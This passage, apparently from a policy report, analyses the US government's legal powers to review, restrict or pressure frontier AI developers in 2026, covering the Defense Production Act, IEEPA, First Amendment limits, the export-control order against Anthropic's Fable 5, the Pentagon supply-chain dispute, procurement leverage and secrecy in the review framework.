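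The DPA's main powers also expire regularly. The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September runs until 11 December 2026 at the latest, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. It extends the DPA only for that period, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* shows. If Congress let the DPA lapse, Title I and Section 705 would expire, but Section 708 would remain in force because it has no expiry date. A House committee approved a longer renewal 41–0 in April. That bill would widen the definition of national defence again, with an emphasis on public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

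### NIST and other agencies

CAISI's parent, NIST, began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its founding law, as amended, covers measurement, research and helping industry with standards. A 2020 statute on AI added work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Neither law lets NIST take a company's product for testing or punish a company that refuses. Congress can give NIST compulsory powers, as it did in a 2002 law that lets the institute's investigators subpoena evidence after a building collapses. Until Congress does the same for AI models, a president cannot make CAISI's tests compulsory by ordering CAISI to require them.

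If CISA's director finds that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the agency gains additional authority under the Homeland Security Act, which it can use without restricting a model. Ball and Frazier propose combining this authority with CAISI's voluntary tests. CAISI would warn CISA if a coming model could endanger county election offices, for example, and CISA would use its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help them find and repair weaknesses. The company would only need to allow the test two or three weeks before launch. The plan depends on whether CISA, after losing about a third of its staff, could help enough organisations in that time.

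The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could require companies to provide confidential business information for an industry study without accusing them of wrongdoing. It could also sue over an "unfair or deceptive" practice. In earlier data cases, it reached settlements that required outside audits and the deletion of models built on illegally collected data. The commission might argue that releasing a model without basic safety work is unfair to consumers. But it would have to bring such cases one at a time, and it has little experience with weapons or national security.

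### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. Biden's AI order used IEEPA for planned rules that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The order relied on an emergency over foreign hacking that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015.

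A president might use the same power to require safety evaluations before an American company sells subscriptions to a model abroad. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a partial licensing regime. IEEPA would not support a ban on selling the model to an American hospital when no foreign interest is involved, but the hospital might still lose access in practice. When the Commerce Department used export-control law in June to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could not reliably separate them from its other users and withdrew the model from everyone.

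IEEPA also has an exception, the Berman Amendment, for "information" and "informational materials." It is unclear whether this covers a model's weights or the text it produces. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that IEEPA is an even weaker legal basis for the June restrictions than the export rules that Commerce used, partly because of this exception. But the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, so officials could describe access to a model as a service and avoid the question of whether it is information.

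Lawyers also mention Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close or take control of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation during a war or national emergency. A very broad reading could include the computers in a data centre. Congress wrote the section with radio stations and navigation in mind, and no president has used it. Ball and Frazier dismiss both Section 606(c) and IEEPA as a basis for reviewing American companies' models.

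The table summarises how far each law would probably go against an unwilling company:

| Law | Demand information | Run a government test | Stop a release in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Section 705 | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| DPA, Title I | Not its purpose | Arguable, through a forced contract | Only by an untested use of allocation |
| NIST's statutes | No | No | No |
| IEEPA | On foreign transactions | Perhaps as a condition of foreign sales | No, except as a side effect |
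| Communications Act, Section 606(c) | No | No | Only by a novel reading |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, for industry studies | Perhaps through a settlement | Case by case, if a court finds the release unfair or deceptive |

### Whether releasing a model is speech

Even a clear statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment. A government order that stops speech before it happens is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in 1971 when it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model is speech, the same presumption would apply to an order blocking the release. It could also apply to a compulsory test if the company had to wait for the result before releasing the model.

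The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the human-readable source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal district court ruled that the code was speech and the licence requirement was a prior restraint. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit also ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. Mark and Scher stress that *Bernstein* binds no other court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

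But a year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech, but reasoned that the government may regulate what code does when someone runs it. This is the best precedent for treating a model as a product. A rule aimed at a model's ability to break into networks would restrict what the model does, regardless of the ideas its developers wanted to express.

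The product argument is stronger for weights than for source code. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, but a person who opened a file of weights would see billions of numbers. Mark and Scher therefore think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and the Institute for Law & AI agrees that the argument for restricting weights may be stronger. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues, in discussing copyright, that people do not write weights the way they write code. It leaves the speech question open but cites law professor Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*.

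The opposing argument is that models produce language, which the First Amendment may protect. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball notes that the technology is a large *language* model and thinks this should count for a lot in court. Developers also choose, through training, what their models will and won't discuss. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some choices platforms make with algorithms are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument would help a company more against an order to retrain its model than against an order to let officials test it, because testing doesn't change the model's answers.

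The government could also concede that a model is speech and argue that the danger justifies the restraint. According to Mark and Scher, it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979, the government used a similar argument to persuade a federal judge to temporarily stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. The government relied on a nuclear secrets statute in that case and has no equivalent for AI. A successful simulated attack would be useful evidence, but if other companies already sold models with the same ability, a judge could doubt that stopping one more would prevent the harm.

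Courts are more tolerant of licensing systems with good procedures. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, required a short fixed deadline and a quick court decision, and it placed the burden of proof on the government. Mark and Scher expect a properly designed approval system for models to survive on this basis. If a later order simply made the present review compulsory, the 30-day limit would help the order in court, but the secret threshold and the lack of an appeal would weigh heavily against it.

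Reporting requirements can also raise free speech objections. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A company resisting a federal reporting requirement could cite that order in its defense.

### What the order's own clauses do

E.O. 14409 avoids most of these problems because it asserts very little authority. Section 3(c) disclaims any licensing power, and the order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States, not the DPA or IEEPA. Section 5(b) requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so the order cannot excuse them from the limits in their own statutes.

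Section 5(a) leaves agencies' other powers intact, as is standard in executive orders. A company can therefore complete the voluntary review and still face export controls or a suit by the Federal Trade Commission.

Several critics argue that the review is already compulsory in practice. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June restrictions on Anthropic the mandatory preclearance that the order disclaimed. The Center for American Progress sees a de facto licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says part of the problem is that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, welcomed its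 rejection of licensing but warned that the secret benchmark could turn the review into gatekeeping.

These critics have a good case about the pressure on companies. But a court would consider each government act separately, along with the law behind it. Commerce cited a statute for the June restrictions, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found that legal basis at least plausible on its face. A judge could strike down those restrictions and leave the voluntary framework in place.

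### Who could sue

A company facing a compulsory test would have the easiest case to bring. It would normally sue the agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside final agency actions that are arbitrary or go beyond the agency's powers. The act does not cover the president, so the company would sue the officials who enforced his order. The clause in E.O. 14409 that denies companies enforceable rights would not stop the suit, because the company would rely on a statute or the Constitution, not the order.

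Steps within the voluntary framework are harder to challenge in court. If the NSA director designates a model as covered, the developer takes on no new legal duty, so a judge might find no final action to review. A company that willingly handed over its model also cannot easily claim that the government forced it to.

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June, at the government's request, is a harder case. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, although the commission called it advice. The court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech. OpenAI could have argued that the request was coercive because it came two weeks after the government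 forced a competitor's models off the market. But it would have had to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, and to sue a government whose goodwill it needed.

Customers can sue too. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June to cancel the Commerce Department's order, according to The Next Web (2026). It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export-control and emergency law, MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. A business that loses a tool it depends on has a concrete injury, which federal courts require. But such a case is weaker if access returns before the court rules. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July, eight days after Legion sued, so the government could argue that nothing remained to decide.

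People with a more general objection would struggle to get a court to hear their case. *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in a sanctions case unrelated to AI, argues that the plaintiffs had no standing because they had not shown that the sanctions restricted their activities at all. It points to the exception for informational materials and adds that the plaintiffs could have asked the Treasury for authorisation. The government would probably respond the same way to a researcher who feared that a future review might delay a useful model.

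Secrecy would make any of these suits harder. The public saw the June letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it four days later. In a dispute over a covered model, judges could read the classified benchmark in private, but the company's lawyers may be unable to see or respond to it, and courts often defer to officials on national security. If an agency broke the framework's terms, a company that had never seen the text could not prove it.

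### Whether a later order could make review compulsory

Trump or a successor could remove Section 3(c) by signing a new order. That would end the current order's commitment not to create a licence, but the president would still lack a statute authorizing mandatory testing or a delay. The withdrawn May draft is not a precedent for mandatory review, because its review was also voluntary, although Steptoe described it as reportedly mandatory.

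An order to report would be the easiest to write because Biden's order provides a model. A new president could require companies to report their hacking tests under Section 705 of the DPA, as long as the act was in force. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the classified benchmark could also influence later regulation or government purchasing rules. A condition in a government contract would bind only companies that wanted the contract.

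Experts disagree most about measures that go further than reporting but stop short of licensing. Chilson thought even Biden's reporting requirements went too far, while the Institute for Law & AI gave little weight to the objections to them. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* lists the DPA and IEEPA among the powers a president might be able to use on AI, but adds that each proposal needs further vetting. Ball and Frazier doubt that a president can force companies into a review at all. Experts disagree much less about a full licensing system, which the institute, Mark and Scher, and Rozenshtein all look to Congress to create.

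If a president tried anyway, a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order within days. Refusing could bring criminal penalties under the DPA. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the DPA and AI, expected Anthropic to respond this way if Hegseth carried out his threat against the company. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. A threat of compulsory testing could work the same way. Ball and Frazier expect companies to accept a voluntary test partly because it may prevent a mandatory one.

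## Export controls and contracts as pressure on companies

The government can hurt an AI company without ordering it to submit a model for testing, either by restricting who may use its products or by no longer buying them. In 2026 the Trump administration did both to Anthropic. These steps affect what a company risks when it deals with the government over a new model, though neither was punishment for refusing a pre-release evaluation.

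### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested the model with the government and received approval to release it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relays an Axios report that the administration had tried to stop the release and failed. Officials may have disagreed with one another. Either way, the US government was among those that helped red-team the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

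At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The order applied everywhere, including inside the United States, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

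Anthropic understood that officials were reacting to the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. But the reason given in the letter, which Reuters saw, was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The two reasons would be connected if the jailbreak unlocked the hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, because a foreign service could then have signed up as an ordinary customer and used those abilities.

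Anthropic denied that the jailbreak did this. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It also argued that every company's safeguards have some narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every company.

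On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether other available models had the same capability, whether officials had tested those models against the same standard, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

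### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that an annex to his letter listed the organisations for which Anthropic no longer needed a licence. About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in the month, and Anthropic called the approved group small. Under E.O. 14409 developers and officials choose trusted partners together, but here the government made the final decision. The letter also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government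 on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The following month, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely, a White House official said that companies did not need such permission.

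The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic published four on 30 June:

- early government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company staff working alongside the evaluators
- prompt warnings to officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
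- computing power and dedicated teams for joint research
- work with other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

This is the closest thing to a documented case of the government using other powers to obtain a promise of pre-release access. How much the pressure added is unclear, because Anthropic had already been giving the government models to test for nearly two years and described the commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals.

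The settlement did not directly address the worry in the letter of 12 June. Fable 5 returned to users around the world with a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak. The classifier makes the model less useful to a foreign intelligence service but does not stop one from opening an account. Axios noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

### The Export Control Reform Act

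Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of "dual-use" products, which have civilian and military uses. Commerce usually publishes rules on which products need a licence for which destinations. It can also privately notify one company by letter that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has regularly sent these "is-informed" letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern specific customers and often come before a public rule.

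The House members understood the June letter to be based on a regulation about military intelligence users and on the act's provisions for emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its power over emerging technologies. The letter could apply to people inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed" export. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco would therefore have needed a licence to use Fable 5.

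The letter was broader than earlier ones, which kept certain goods from certain buyers. It covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter also contrasted sharply with the administration's May 2025 announcement that it would rescind a Biden-era AI export rule, which it said burdened companies.

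The legal basis has at least two weak points. Customers abroad normally use a model by sending requests to the company's computers, without receiving a copy, and experts told Reuters that the export regulations do not control this kind of remote access. The House members also asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

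A company would struggle to put these arguments to a judge. The act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. The company could still claim that Commerce had violated the Constitution or gone beyond the statute. Lawfare makes the second argument about a similar limit on court review in supply-chain law, saying that the limit protects only actions the statute authorises. But Commerce can withdraw a letter before a court rules, as it did here. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so it never tested these claims in court.

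### Whether Commerce can recall a model

For 18 days the letter worked like a product recall. This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of E.O. 14409, although the order's disclaimer of licensing does not affect export law.

Still, this power is narrower than a general power of recall. Anthropic had to shut out Americans only because it could not tell them apart from other users. A company that verified its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans, though it would have to cut off its foreign users and some of its own staff. Commerce must also point to a danger from abroad, so the power is better suited to foreign espionage than to, for example, fraud among Americans. And a letter would do little about a model whose weights are already public, because the export regulations generally exempt published software and technology.

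But Commerce could send such a letter before a launch. The company would then have to limit the launch to verified Americans or wait, which for most companies would amount to a government-imposed delay. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Wingrove and Metz write that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 that month under pressure from the administration, but they do not report that anyone threatened it with export controls.

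Lutnick withdrew the June letter but kept the power to send another. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government relies on blunt tools because it lacks both a trusted, standard way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. A smaller remedy for Fable 5 might have been to set a deadline for fixing the classifier while the model stayed online.

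In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said officials should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it added that strong regulation should apply equally to all frontier developers. The company has a commercial interest in such a law, which would bind its competitors too and make it harder for officials to single Anthropic out. But the law would also give the government a power that the government now largely lacks, over releases to American customers.

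### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The government can also pressure a company as its customer. The Defense Department had already done this to Anthropic in a dispute over a contract term. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused.

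That day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. Agencies not involved in the dispute had already begun to stop using Claude. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Claude, three months before E.O. 14409 made it one of the lead agencies for reviewing frontier models.

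Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In late March, as MeriTalk reported, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred the administration from enforcing the ban on Claude. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The two courts' later rulings also went opposite ways:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
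|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| View of the government's case | Retaliation for criticism | "Ample support" for finding a security risk |

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, neither side disputed that the company could not access a model once the military had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not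 trust a company that criticised it in the press. The court held that the government had violated the statute and Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

The court also pointed to behaviour that did not fit a fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports the court cited, the NSA began deploying Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a security risk.

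The Defense Department and outside cloud providers had also run security tests and independent evaluations on every new Claude model before operational use, and Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nothing in the government's record explained why those tests would miss the hidden biases that the memo warned about. Good test results therefore did not protect Anthropic once it was in a dispute with the department over something else.

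The appeals court in Washington allowed the government much more discretion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's responsibility. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found a covered risk in the continued use of Claude in the department's systems by the department or its contractors.

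In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

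On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

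Both decisions can stand for now because they concern different statutes. Claude remains excluded from the Defense Department's systems, but Anthropic can still sell to other agencies. In September the company offered Fable 5.1 on its government platform, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Fable 5.1 Now On Claude for Government, Says Anthropic’s Teresa Carlson*.

### How contracts could make the review compulsory

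*‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) argued in June that federal purchasing could turn the review under E.O. 14409 into a requirement. Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, reasons that most agency buyers cannot judge a frontier model's hacking ability, and none wants to have chosen the model that later causes a major incident. They will therefore rely on a central assessment, and a model that has gone through the government's review will look like the safer purchase.

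She describes three ways to turn that preference into a condition:

- Congress could write it into purchasing law. It did this for disabled users' access to technology, and suppliers then built accessibility into products they sold to everyone.
- The White House could issue guidance that agencies turn into contract clauses.
- A contracting officer could give credit for taking part in the review when comparing bids.

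The third needs no new rule, and an advantage in one year's tenders can become a minimum requirement in a later year. Tillipman's main precedent is FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services. It began as guidance and soon became, in practice, a requirement for selling cloud services to agencies. Congress later wrote it into law.

Contract terms can also reach developers that never deal with the government. In 2026 the Energy Department introduced a clause on political bias in AI that applies to subcontractors at every level. If a similar clause required a review of covered frontier models, a firm selling the department a scheduling tool built on such a model would have to get the developer to agree to the review or switch models. Contractors have a legal reason to insist, because they can face claims under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes their own certification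 of compliance false.

The argument is plausible but remains a forecast. Tillipman wrote before the voluntary framework existed, and no federal contract is publicly known to require the review. Her examples concern other subjects, such as political bias and the security of contractors' data. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause is a closer parallel because it applied to frontier developers and he punished a company for rejecting it. But the clause governed how the military could use a model, not whether officials could test it first.

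The closest link to evaluation is a March agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which runs a platform where agencies try out and adopt AI. CAISI agreed to support the platform's evaluation needs. This gives agencies a source of test results but does not require developers to submit unreleased models.

A general requirement would also be awkward to write. The review covers only models above a classified threshold, so a contracting officer could not demand it from every bidder and might not know which models qualified. Officials might instead use the June memorandum on national security AI, which directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. But the memorandum describes its own partnerships with developers as being for "willing" companies, so treating a refusal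 as misconduct would be odd.

The pressure also depends on how much a company sells to the government, directly or through others. Anthropic could afford to lose its main Pentagon agreement, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, as investors valued the company at over $900 billion by June 2026. But in March Anthropic told the appeals court that under the wider ban it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, because other firms that worked for the military might drop Claude too.

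Google and Microsoft have more to lose directly because they sell cloud services and office software, as well as AI, to the government. Smaller firms that build federal products on another company's model may depend on federal sales the most, but they have no frontier model to submit, so they would pass the pressure on to the companies that supply their models.

### What a company would weigh before submitting a model

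A company that declines the review breaks no law, and no public record shows the government penalising one for declining. The Anthropic cases are weak evidence that the government would do so, because Anthropic had shared Fable 5 with the government and its dispute with the Pentagon was about military use. The cases do show how quickly officials can damage a company. Agencies began cutting off Claude on the day Trump announced the ban, about a month before the California court suspended it, and the June order ended before Anthropic had tested it in court.

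Submitting a model for testing does not prevent this either. Anthropic had worked with government testers before releasing Fable 5 and still lost the model three days after launch. A company that wants more certainty could ask for a written account of what the testers found and which weaknesses they considered acceptable. Commerce could still send a letter, but a sudden change of view would be harder to explain to Congress or a judge.

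A better reason to take part is that resolving an objection before launch costs a company much less than having to cut off paying customers later. But a review also gives early evidence of a model's weaknesses to a government that can restrict exports, and the public does not know whether the framework stops testers from passing their findings to Commerce. Refusing the review offers only limited protection, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale; the report that led to the June order, for example, came from Amazon.

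These pressures affect companies differently. A developer with many foreign customers and no federal contracts is vulnerable to an export letter but has little to fear from procurement rules. It could reduce its export risk by learning to verify its users' nationality. A large federal supplier would probably submit its model even if it expected little from the test, because its other government business is worth more to it than avoiding a month's delay. If the September ruling stands, such a supplier will also have less legal protection in a dispute with the Pentagon, including one over how the Pentagon may use a model it received for testing.

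## Secrecy, conflicts of interest and outside checks

Companies helped write the terms of the review under E.O. 14409, and the agency that decides which models the review covers also wants to use such models. Either conflict of interest could distort the review. Outsiders can hardly tell whether this has happened, because the test is classified and the White House has not published the framework.

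### Companies that help write their own terms

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the benchmark, so a company cannot simply choose easier tasks. Companies have more influence over the framework, which covers matters such as which version of a model officials get and how they must protect it. A company benefits from a shorter or narrower review whether or not its model is safe, because it can launch sooner and testers have less time to find a problem.

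Officials would find it hard to test models without the companies' help, though. Developers know which instructions and tools bring out a model's full ability, and testers without that knowledge may underestimate what the model can do. The US aviation regulator relies on industry even more heavily, letting aircraft makers' staff carry out many of its checks.

Large companies also benefit from terms that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. If the framework required a secure facility and ten engineers on call for a month, OpenAI could easily provide them, but a startup with 60 employees might have to stop other work. According to Nolan, some people worry that a few dominant firms increasingly shape AI rules in private conversations, and smaller and open-source developers fear that the result will entrench closed models.

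There is little evidence of such harm so far. A small company can skip a voluntary review, and open-weight models, which many of the challengers release, are reportedly excluded. The disadvantage would become serious if banks, hospitals or federal agencies began to require reviewed models and a small developer could not get a review.

### The NSA as judge and user

The NSA's director sets the threshold and, on the usual reading of the order, decides whether each model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves no outside party with the technical expertise to catch a mistake.

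The agency also wants frontier models for its own work, and a lower threshold could give it more of them. Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use the director's discretion against companies they dislike. A developer that suspected this could not check its score.

The NSA may still have set the threshold well, since it probably knows more about hacking than any other agency. A designation also does not oblige a company to do anything. But Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would have less use for hacking tools, but could have other interests. For example, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is also responsible for resisting foreign rules that burden American technology companies.

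The government has dealt with a similar conflict more openly. When an agency discovers a software flaw, the NSA may want to exploit it while other departments want the maker to repair it. A board drawn from several departments, including Commerce and the Treasury, weighs these interests under a charter that the White House published in 2017. The flaws remain secret, but the public charter lists the board's members and what they must consider.

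### What has to be secret

A realistic test of hacking ability contains material that an attacker could use. The simulated network may copy weaknesses found in real ones, and the record of a successful run is a set of instructions for breaking in. Results can be just as sensitive. If testers discover that a model can take over a control system that power companies use, attackers would learn from an early announcement which model to use and what to target. A public threshold would also let a developer adjust a model to score just below it.

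These are good reasons to classify the benchmark, but they do not justify withholding the whole framework, which the order does not classify. Critics who disagree about what the rules should be cannot check the existing ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected in a post quoted by Nolan: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, expects the closed process to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

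The report on Zero Energy by Britain's AI Security Institute shows how much testers can publish safely. It gives success rates, running times and costs, and discloses the setup mistake. Readers can judge the result without getting instructions for repeating the attack.

A similar division would work for the American review:

| Information | Reason for secrecy | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
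| Test tasks and solutions | Attackers could copy them; developers could train on them | The kinds of ability tested |
| Exact threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Who sets it and how often they revise it |
| Weaknesses found in real systems | Attackers could use them before a repair | A summary after the repair |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves would know where to look for access | The criteria for choosing partners |
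| Number of reviews | Slight, unless the number identifies a company | Yearly totals |
| Appeal procedure | None | The full procedure |

Yearly statistics could include how many models companies submitted, how many the NSA designated, how long the reviews took and how often officials asked for a delay. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a count of one might identify the company, in which case officials could publish a range instead. US intelligence agencies already release yearly statistics on secret surveillance without naming the targets.

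The order has no appeal procedure, so officials would have to create one before they could publish it. It could, for example, let a company ask cleared specialists from another agency to repeat a disputed test. Public criteria for trusted partners would help a rural hospital decide whether to apply and make it easier to notice if officials were favouring a developer's best customers.

### When executives advise the government

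Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to limit the influence of outside advisers who meet officials in private. It covers committees, task forces and similar groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, if any member is not a federal employee. Such a group must:

- file a charter that states its purpose
- have members who fairly balance the relevant points of view
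- announce its meetings, normally 15 days ahead, and open them to the public
- keep minutes and make its papers available
- meet only when a designated federal official is present.

Officials may close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets. Even then, the public can find out that the group exists and who belongs to it.

The act does not apply to groups made up only of federal employees, or to committees of the CIA or the Federal Reserve. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee of that office on national security grounds, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can exempt that department's committees, including one that CISA uses. The NSA has no general exemption of its own. Federal regulations also exempt meetings where officials exchange facts with outsiders or ask each of them for advice, without seeking a joint recommendation.

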